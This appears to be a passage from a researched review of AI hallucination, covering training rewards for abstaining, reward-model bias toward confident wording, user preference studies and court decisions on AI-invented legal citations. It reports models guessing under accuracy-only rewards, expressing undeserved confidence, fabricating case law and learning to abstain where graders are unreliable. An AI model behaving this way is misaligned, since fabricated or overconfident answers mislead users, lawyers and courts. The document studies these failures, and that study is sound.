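These results are the clearest evidence that the reward itself causes guessing. When abstaining scored the same as an error, both models nearly stopped abstaining and gave more wrong answers than before training. When abstaining scored 0, Llama gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers than the copy trained under the first rule, and Qwen about four fifths fewer. Llama also gave 6 fewer right answers per 100 questions, and Qwen gave 10 fewer.

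Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining, this time giving Llama retrieved documents. As the reward rose from −0.5 to 0 to +0.5, wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% to 16%, and right answers fell from 58% to 57% to 51%. They conclude that 0 works best, but they ranked the models by right answers minus wrong ones, a score that also counts an abstention as 0. For a user who values an abstention at half a right answer, the model trained at +0.5 scores highest.

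In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) added "I don't know" as a fifth option to four-option medical exam questions and varied the reward for choosing it. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong answer scored -1. The second column below gives the chance of being right at which answering and abstaining have the same expected reward. The other columns show the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

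| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance of being right | Qwen 4B | Granite 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 65 / 27 / 7 | 45 / 49 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 61 / 39 / 0 | 49 / 51 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60 / 33 / 7 | 46 / 46 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 56 / 27 / 16 | 15 / 6 / 78 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 48 / 10 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

Both models abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose. At −0.5, even a random guess among four options scores as well on average as abstaining, and neither model abstained at all. But the same reward affected the two models very differently, and Granite ended up answering nothing. Qwen gave fewer wrong answers at +0.3, about 17 fewer per 100 than before training, but it also gave about 17 fewer right ones. At 0 it gave 10 fewer right answers and as many wrong ones as before. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each figure could easily be off by several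 points, but these results are much less encouraging than those of Wei and colleagues.

### Why the reward sometimes fails

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model already tries. If all four attempts in the earlier example are answers, the two rewards that Wei and colleagues compared give identical scores, and training does not move the model towards abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) shows that a larger penalty does not help in its setup, because the penalty lowers every answer's score by the same amount and each answer stays the same distance from the group's average.

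Jha and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved from multiple choice to open-ended maths. Granite almost never abstained before training, and with an abstention reward of −0.25 it never learned to. It ended with 66% right, 34% wrong and no abstentions. The researchers then trained a copy on written examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers, and applied reinforcement learning afterwards. This copy got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. It made half as many errors as the untrained model, as the researchers report. Compared with the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, it gave 8 fewer wrong answers and 31 fewer right ones per 100 questions.

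What a model learns also depends on how its answers are graded. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to mark answers. When they switched to a simple fixed rule, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. A strict rule presumably marks many good answers wrong because of their wording, which makes abstaining the safest choice. Terven and colleagues checked 150 responses from their own study and found 40 that exact matching had marked wrong but a human reviewer judged correct. They did not pick the responses at random, so the true error rate could be quite different. Legal memos and long medical answers are even harder to mark, so a penalty for errors could teach a model to avoid the questions on which the grader is unreliable.

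### Separating the answer from the decision to show it

Another approach lets the model answer everything but makes it report how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, while the same answer given with 10% confidence scores −0.01. A model that is right 60% of the time gets the highest average score by reporting 60% confidence. Deliberately giving a bad answer with low confidence does not help, since the researchers prove that the average reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

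The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that came with background paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs. The model trained with the new reward was 62.1% accurate, compared with 63.0% for a copy rewarded only for correctness, but its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 for the copy. On six other tests, training on correctness alone widened the gap from 40 points to 46, while the new reward narrowed it to 21.

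The model gave as many wrong answers as before, but now with a useful warning. That is an improvement under the definition Yona and her co-authors prefer, which counts only confident errors as hallucinations. A deployer could also set a cutoff and hide any answer below it.

Terven and colleagues compared a separate checker of this kind with training the model itself to abstain. For both methods, they trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The prompt stated how confident the model had to be to answer, and this threshold determined the rewards. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer earned 0.15, a wrong one lost 0.85 and an abstention earned 0. The checker, which the researchers call a selector, was another trained copy of the model. It read a question and a proposed answer, estimated the chance that the answer was right, and released the answer only if that chance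 exceeded the threshold.

The table shows the number of right and wrong answers per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates and averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%. The last column comes from Natural Questions, a second dataset that neither method used for training.

| Method | TriviaQA: right / wrong | Natural Questions: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45 / 34 | 15 / 42 |
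| Original model, filtered by its own confidence | 16 / 5 | 4 / 7 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four recipes | 22 / 6 | 5 / 5 |
| Trained selector | 26 / 4 | 5 / 4 |

The selector kept more right answers than the other two cautious methods without letting through more wrong ones. It took about 40 minutes to train, compared with two hours for each reinforcement-learning run. On Natural Questions, though, only 57% of the answers it released were right. That is below both thresholds, so a system that never answered would have scored higher.

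All four reinforcement-learning recipes that Terven and colleagues tested cut wrong answers by more than half compared with the original model, but they also led to considerably fewer right ones. The researchers call the results inconclusive only with respect to the differences between the recipes. In an earlier phase, they compared penalising errors with rewarding correctness alone. The penalty led to better scores for all three models they trained, on both datasets, when errors counted against the model.

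### Stating the payoffs without retraining

Businesses that rent a model usually cannot retrain it, but they can change its instructions. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer was worth +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention +0.4. The prompt also asked for a confidence figure and listed five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. They tested this on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. The table, again calculated from published rates, compares answers per 100 questions with a plain prompt and with the full instructions.

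| Model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45 → 36 | 52 → 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56 → 48 | 44 → 23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31 → 22 | 66 → 23 |

Each model gave 8 or 9 fewer right answers and between 22 and 43 fewer wrong ones, a better trade-off than some of the training experiments achieved. The payoffs account for only part of this. With the confidence figure and the principles but no payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of questions instead of 56%, and 43% of its answers were wrong instead of 36%.

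However, the models did not use the payoffs to calculate when to answer. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only above a 70% chance of being right, yet all three models were right on less than 70% of the questions they answered. In a version without the principles, the researchers raised the stated penalty from 1 point to 100, which should have made GPT-5 mini abstain unless it was more than 99% sure. But about 42% of its answers were still wrong. Raising the payoff for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 reduced that share to about 29%, but with that payoff the model should not have answered anything. A business can make a model more cautious by stating payoffs, but it should measure the result rather than assume the model will meet the threshold.

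### Doubt that does not reach the answer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often express doubt in their working and then give a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the source of this failure in ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible opening. On 27% of unanswerable questions, the top-scoring opening for an answer outscored the top-scoring opening for an abstention. The researchers traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small share of the model's components, typically about 5%. In their account, the components that favour answering act early, and those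 that favour abstaining act later and often too weakly.

Their interventions support only part of this account. Amplifying the components that favour abstaining reduced unwarranted answers from 30% to 20% but raised needless abstentions from 32% to 42%. Disabling the components that favour answering mostly turned abstentions into answers, the opposite of the expected effect. The researchers suggest that these components also help to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so the two groups may not be simple opposites.

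A small classifier trained on readings from these components made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own preferences. It also cut needless abstentions to 13%, so the models had information about answerability that they were not using well. But the study does not address wrong answers to answerable questions. It also did not vary any reward, so it cannot show that accuracy-only training causes the failure.

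### From open models to commercial assistants

Most of these models are far smaller than a leading commercial assistant. The largest model that Wei and colleagues trained, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, improved less than the small ones. Its wrong answers fell from 29% to 21% on average, and its accuracy did not drop. A stronger model has fewer errors to remove and may already have had some training in caution.

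The tasks are also narrow, since nearly all the training questions have one short answer that a program can mark as right, wrong or missing. A legal brief contains dozens of claims, and the best response to a doubtful one may be to leave out a citation and write the rest. None of these experiments rewarded a model for leaving out only the doubtful part of an answer.

Developers do not publish full details of the rewards they use to train their commercial models. OpenAI has disclosed that it rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but outsiders do not know how much weight this had relative to correctness. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 are more cautious by default on SimpleQA, which could be due to a reward for abstaining, written examples or standing instructions. Assistants also learn from reward models built on human ratings. If raters prefer confident answers, that training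 could undo some of the caution learned from a penalty for errors.

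## Preference studies: whether people reward confident answers

The usual commercial argument for guessing starts from the claim that people rate confident answers higher. Reward models trained on those ratings learn to give lower scores to answers that express doubt, and assistants trained with those reward models then sound surer than they should. The argument concludes that a company selling a less confident assistant would lose its users. Researchers have tested every step except this last one, which matters most to a developer's revenue.

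### How people judge confident, hedged and missing answers

People are poor at telling from an explanation whether a model is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. Each person judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the model's internal probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations were higher for the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, where chance is 50%.

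The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were appropriately less confident in answers that began "I am not sure". But they were more confident in answers with long explanations, so an assistant can gain trust by writing more, even though the extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues also found that participants' estimates were closer to the truth when the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve, probably because few of them knew the subjects. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

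Citations can also make an answer look reliable. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who put their own questions to two anonymous search assistants and chose the better reply. Longer replies and replies with more citations tended to win. The researchers used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether the cited pages supported the claims. Supporting citations were associated with winning (a coefficient of 0.29 in their statistical model of the votes), and irrelevant citations were associated with it almost as strongly (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

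These are correlations, and replies with many citations may be better in other ways. Still, the near-tie suggests that few voters opened the links. Voters who don't open links would also reward made-up references.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured how hedging affects people's decisions in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of the groups, the researchers randomly chose half of the answers to begin with a hedge, so hedging did not indicate which answers were wrong.

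| What participants saw | Right answers overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Desire to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% | 3.25 |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but…" | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% | 2.91 |
| Half with "It's not clear, but…" | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% | – |

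The phrase "I'm not sure" helped people make better decisions but made them less keen to use the system, so a developer who went by the last column would remove it. The impersonal version did not reduce the system's appeal, but its smaller gain in accuracy could be due to chance. The study probably understates how much hedges can help, since a real system should hedge more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

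Unlike a hedged response, an abstention gives the user no answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, compared abstaining with fabricating. They showed 599 American adults 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some of the AI's answers were correct and others were deliberately false. In four of the five groups, the AI also refused to answer either two or four of the questions.

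Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The published averages are about 3.8 for a correct answer, 3.0 for a false one and 1.2 for a bare "I'm unable to answer that question". This is the most direct evidence that people penalise abstention more than fabrication.

Nahar and colleagues stress that participants preferred false answers to refusals despite recognising that the false answers were less accurate. But participants recognised this only weakly, rating false answers about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.9 for correct ones. Since the typical participant thought a false answer was fairly accurate, the results do not show that people want answers they know to be wrong.

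When the AI refused two questions, adding a short explanation, such as "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information", raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.2 to 1.9. When it refused four, satisfaction rose only to 1.4, which could be chance. *Let Them Down Easy! (2025)* also found that users rated direct refusals far below full answers, but those refusals were on safety grounds, and users may resent them for different reasons than refusals for lack of information.

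Participants rated the answers of an AI that refused some questions as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. In this experiment they were right, because half of the answers given were false in every group. A model that abstains when it is unsure should be more reliable on the questions it does answer, and its users might eventually notice.

### What reward models learn from the ratings

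Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined public collections of human ratings that developers had used to train a reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.0% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they chose, a small difference. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, and raters most liked plain statements without either kind of phrase.

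Plain statements also sound confident to readers, so a fabricated answer can lead them to rely on it even if it contains no claim of certainty. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants only the opening words of an answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look it up. Participants relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that declared certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

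The reward model trained on these ratings also scored plain statements highest. For questions about capital cities, it gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, openings that declared certainty 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt −1.86. The scores have no natural unit, so their order means more than the size of the gaps.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor confident answers even when the confidence is undeserved. They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and added a confidence score out of 10 to each. When two copies of the same answer had different confidence scores, the reward models rated the copy with the higher score above the other, whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse answer had a high confidence score and the better one had a low score, the reward models rated the worse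 answer above the better one much more often than they had without the scores.

Newer reward models still show the bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the one that Zhou and her co-authors had used and the one that led a public ranking at the time. A good reward model should rank answers in the same order as OpenAI's Model Spec, from best to worst: right and unhedged, right but hedged, wrong but hedged, and wrong and unhedged.

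All five reward models broke this order by scoring unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. They also sometimes scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one. When the right answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy at scoring it above a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

The researchers removed much of this bias without retraining the reward models. They recorded each model's internal activity on hedged answers and on the same answers stated plainly, and used the average difference as the direction that represents hedging. They removed the part of each answer's representation that lay along this direction before the model scored it.

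After this change, the reward models preferred plain wording on questions where they could pick out the right answer, and hedged wording where they could not. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. Fein and colleagues studied only open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the leading companies' reward models may be better or worse. But the result suggests that developers can fix this bias with little loss of general accuracy.

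### Whether the bias reaches the assistant

A reward model's bias matters only if the assistant learns it during training. Zhou and colleagues compared early GPT and Llama 2 models at different stages of training. The base models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the versions trained on human feedback expressed certainty more often than doubt. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard (2023)* had already reported preliminary evidence that such training makes models more assertive. Both studies used models that are now old, and successive versions of a commercial model differ in many ways besides the feedback.

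Leng and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The Llama model's stated confidence varied widely from question to question before reinforcement learning with a reward model, but was nearly always high afterwards.

They then changed the reward to see whether the overconfidence would shrink. In one version, they trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Compared with ordinary training, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.4 percentage points on school maths problems, and accuracy rose by 2.7 points. In another version, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its scores:

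adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score for the answer without its confidence statement, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1 and an answer scores 0. The reward falls to −0.8 if the model claimed 90% confidence and rises to 0.8 if it claimed 10%.

Both methods reduced overconfidence across six sets of questions, which is good evidence that the reward had been causing some of it. But the second method checks confidence against the reward model's score for the answer. If a fabrication is plausible enough to score above average, the formula rewards the model for expressing high confidence in it.

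Preference training does not always make a model less likely to abstain from answering. The open model Tülu 3 generally abstained more often after preference training, although GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the answers used in that training. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 also abstain often on SimpleQA, and their developers presumably used human ratings. Developers can choose what goes into a preference dataset and can use it to reward many qualities besides confidence.

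Correcting a bias towards long answers may also worsen the bias towards confident ones. *Reward Bias Substitution (2026)* argues that if developers penalise length, a model may shorten its answers by dropping hedges. The researchers did not test this directly, but the concern is reasonable, since many developers try to stop reward models from favouring length.

### Whether admitting ignorance drives users away

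Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argued in September 2025 that OpenAI's solution to hallucination would ruin ChatGPT. His essay for The Conversation also appeared in Live Science as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing accepts that a model would hallucinate less if told to answer only above a confidence threshold. But he argues that people used to getting an answer to almost anything would leave if ChatGPT kept responding "I don't know". He suggests they could leave if it gave that response just 30% of the time, according to Briefly's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*. He also argues that measuring uncertainty would greatly increase running costs.

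The argument about cost depends on the method. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested makes three calls per question, which would be expensive for a free chatbot, but a model trained to abstain needs only one. Cost may rule out the most thorough checks for casual use, but it does not force a developer to ship a model that guesses.

The 30% figure is an assumption, and probably too high for ordinary use. Claude Opus 4.5 abstains about that often on SimpleQA, but SimpleQA is a set of hard factual questions. In Miroyan and colleagues' data, only 19% of prompts were simple factual lookups, even though people had come to the site to try search assistants. An assistant that abstained on 30% of those would decline about 6% of all prompts. Many of the other prompts also involve facts, but the assistant can often leave out a doubtful detail and still do most of the task.

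There appear to be no public data linking abstention to lost users. The experiments by Kim, Nahar and their colleagues come closest, but they measured opinions in single sessions that typically lasted about 20 minutes. Participants were paid to consider questions they had not chosen, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. A developer could get much better evidence by giving a random group of users a more cautious assistant and counting how many were still using it six months later. The large companies may well have done this, but they have not published the results.

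People may also feel differently about a confident answer once they learn it was wrong. Zhou and colleagues ran a game in which participants saw 50 questions about obscure capitals, each with an answer from an AI called Marvin. Participants earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. They found out after each round whether they had chosen well.

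When Marvin expressed certainty only on right answers and doubt only on wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. Marvin gave a second group five wrong answers with certainty during the first 20 rounds. Its wording was reliable for the remaining 30 rounds, but this group still made the right choice only 86% of the time. A third group saw Marvin express doubt about five right answers and recovered fully, reaching 98% in the later rounds.

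Early overconfidence therefore did more lasting harm than early underconfidence. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants to screen out careless ones. The game also measured how well people used Marvin, not whether they would have come back to it.

A product can admit doubt without losing much trust. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw no information about the model's uncertainty rated their confidence in the model at 3.58 out of 5. Three groups who saw this information in different forms gave ratings between 3.44 and 3.62.

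How useful a hedge is depends on where it appears. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges placed on exactly the turns of a shared task where the AI was wrong. People's acceptance of wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right turns barely changed. When the AI's own uncertainty decided where the hedges went, 13 out of 42 fell on right turns. Acceptance then fell by 16 percentage points on hedged wrong turns and by 18 points on right turns, though both changes could be due to chance. If hedges make people doubt right and wrong answers equally, users have good reason to find them annoying.

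In the ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected, a false answer scored about 3.0 and an explained refusal 1.9 at best. If users who discover an error lower their rating to 1, the bottom of the scale, then as a rough estimate they would have to discover more than about 55% of errors before false answers averaged less than explained refusals. For bare refusals, the threshold is about 90%. On these assumptions, a casual chatbot whose users rarely check its answers would still get higher ratings by making things up than by refusing. The calculation changes when users discover most errors, or when errors harm them much more than a disappointing answer would.

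## Court records: invented citations and who pays for them

The other side in a lawsuit has good reason to look up the cases cited in a brief, and a lawyer who cites one that does not exist can lose money, a client or the right to appear in that court. Judges describe these incidents in written decisions, so outsiders can study them, which they can rarely do with other chatbot errors.

*Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, was the first widely known case involving citations invented by AI. Two New York lawyers, whose research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, used ChatGPT to prepare a brief and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned these decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like the full opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P.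 Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

Castel attached one of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his order. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, copied the text of *Varghese* into their databases, with links to other fake cases. They removed it within days.

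### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, started a public database of such decisions in April 2025. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated tools (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). According to the database's page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, a decision normally qualifies if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Each entry is one decision, regardless of how many fabrications it describes or whether it ended in a fine or a warning.

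The database held 719 decisions in January 2026, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). It held 1,455 by 17 May and 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States. The newest total, from Robert's article of 23 November, is 2,334.

The number of decisions per quarter, however, has started to fall. Charlotin has logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

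Some of this decline may disappear as he adds more decisions. The four figures total 1,390, leaving 944 entries dated before 2026. The database held only 719 in January, so he must have added at least 225 older decisions since then, an increase of nearly a third. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 grew by the same proportion, it would reach about 490 decisions, more than the first quarter has now.

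At least part of the decline appears to be real, because the database grew by about five decisions a day between mid-May and 10 October, but by only about three and a half a day from then until 23 November. That pace also depends on how much time Charlotin spends looking, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

### Why the count is not an error rate

Even a complete count would not show how often models invent cases. A fabrication has to pass through several stages before it reaches the database, and the number of entries is roughly a product:

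entries = filings × share drafted with AI × share of those drafts with a fabrication × share of fabrications the filer misses × share of the rest that a court notices and describes

Only the third factor depends mainly on the model, and the others have been changing too. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in almost none of the Santa Clara County complaints examined from 2022, but in more than a third of those from 2026. The exact share is uncertain because one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their estimate by comparing the complaints with filings from Charlotin's database and filings from before ChatGPT.

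Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, which raises the last factor. Free tools for checking citations, such as those Hicks describes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026), can raise the count if opponents use them on a brief or lower it if the brief's author uses them first.

The count has risen sharply even as models improved. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT on the same 92 legal drafting prompts. It checked more than 8,000 citations and counted as fake any that matched no real case or paired a real reference with the wrong case name. About 25% of the GPT-3.5 models' citations were fake, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024. The database's American entries rose from 11 in 2023 to 37 in 2024 and 524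 in 2025, according to Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026).

Fake citations then became more common again, at least for free users. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, produced them 6.57% of the time. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so a filer has more to check. If every citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being fake, a brief with 15 citations would have about a 64% chance of containing at least one fake. At 1.23%, the chance would be about 17%. Fakes probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower both figures.

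Decisions also lag behind filings. A ruling from October 2026 may concern a brief written in the spring with a model that its developer has since replaced. The decline during 2026 could therefore partly reflect models released in 2025. It could also partly reflect lawyers who grew more careful after reading about other lawyers' fines.

Nobody knows how many fabrications courts miss. UNC Law Library notes that the public sees only cases in which someone got caught and the court wrote about it. Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. The known cases are few compared with the 633,000 civil cases pending in American federal courts in 2025, but that comparison doesn't measure how often AI-drafted briefs contain fabrications.

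### Who gets caught

Most of the people in the database have no lawyer. In October 2025, Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* reported 160 American cases involving people who represented themselves and 114 involving lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database a year later and counted 885 and 587, respectively. Lawyers' share stayed at about 40% while the total grew fivefold.

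The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of confirmed and suspected British cases of AI hallucination, which reached 100 in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) attributes 64% of them to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. He knew of only two or three British cases in February 2025, and had expected better technology to largely solve the problem by now.

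Pfefferkorn also looked up the firms behind the 114 American lawyer cases. Half were lawyers working alone, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Small firms make up much of the American profession, and she had no figures on how many filings each group submits, so these shares don't show that small firms are more careless. But money may well play a part. The lawyers in *Mata* turned to ChatGPT after struggling with a limited legal research subscription, and people without lawyers usually have no subscription.

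Courts often don't learn which tool a lawyer used. The table compares Pfefferkorn's figures with Vaquill's. Some cases involve more than one tool, and the last row depends on which products count as legal tools.

| American lawyer cases | To October 2025 | To October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 114 | 587 |
| Tool named | 34 (30%) | 117 (20%) |
| ChatGPT or another GPT model | 18 | about 57 |
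| Claude | 5 | 14 |
| Copilot | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 5 |
| Products sold to lawyers | about 11 | 30 to 40 |

ChatGPT accounts for about half of the named tools in both years. That is weak evidence about its reliability, because a popular tool will appear often even if it makes few errors. Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase* reports that lawyers increasingly name specialist legal products. The number of times these products are named has grown, but their share of the named tools was about a third in 2025 and no higher in 2026. Lawyers also choose what to disclose, and one who relied on a respected legal product has more reason to mention it than one who used a free chatbot.

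### From invented cases to false quotations

The database distinguishes between invented cases, false quotations, and real cases that do not support the point made. A filing can contain all three. In 50 consecutive entries from the first half of November 2025, 39 included something wholly invented, nearly always a case or a law. Of the same 50, 21 included a misrepresented source and 16 included a false quotation.

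The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in February 2026 that AI hallucinations in court filings now often take the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026).

According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, decided in Delaware in November 2026, cited real cases but included fake quotations from them. After someone pointed this out, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place. The court made him pay $2,500. Brinsa also reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

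Charlotin's categories would allow a proper comparison between years, but so far the evidence of a shift is mainly judges' impressions and individual cases. If the shift is real, better models may not be the only cause. Anyone can check whether a case exists by searching for its name, but checking a quotation or a holding requires reading the decision. As more filers run the quick search, invented cases will become rarer in court even if models produce as many as before.

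### What courts do to the filer

The largest sum any American lawyers in the database have had to pay is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a dispute over an Oregon vineyard. The court set the amount in orders issued in December 2025 and March 2026. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases from their brief but kept the statements of law that rested on them, and the court called this a cover-up.

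Two federal appeals courts imposed much smaller fines in 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months and required their firm to certify its filings for two years. The court indicated that an early admission and apology might have reduced the penalty. The size of a fine therefore depends heavily on how the lawyer behaved after the invented citations were discovered, which is unrelated to how unreliable the model was.

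Most filers face little or no penalty. Vaquill found a payment of more than $1 in 158 of the 587 American lawyer entries, with a median of $3,000. Of the 50 entries from November 2025, 21 record no consequence and 13 record only a warning or admonishment. Judges also disagree about how to punish the same conduct. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions like those the court had imposed in other recent cases.

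Langham's figures do not clearly show that the typical penalty has become harsher, although she argues that judges have run out of patience. Courts ordered payments in 97 of 524 American cases in 2025, or 19%, and in 58 of 668 cases in the first seven months of 2026, or 9%. Referrals to disciplinary bodies fell from 11% to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases were still open, so both 2026 shares will probably rise.

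Some courts have tried to prevent errors by changing their rules. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that they cite them accurately. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for all its lawyers but decided against it. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) lists two further proposals, one to make filers attach copies of any unpublished case they cite and another to make courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office, which would give researchers a better count.

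These rules work on the filer. If they succeed, fewer fabrications will reach judges, but the models will invent cases as often as before.

### Tools sold as reliable

Several companies sell lawyers research tools that retrieve documents from the company's own legal collection before answering. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted refusals, replies that missed the question and correct statements without a source as incomplete.

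| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | more than 1 in 6 |

These shares are of all questions. Among the questions each tool answered, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI and well over 40% for the other two. Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

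In many of the published examples, the tools misstated real sources, so the results do not mean that they invented cases a sixth to a third of the time. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held, and Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law as valid while citing the decision that had struck it down. A lawyer who only checked that the cases existed would have missed both errors.

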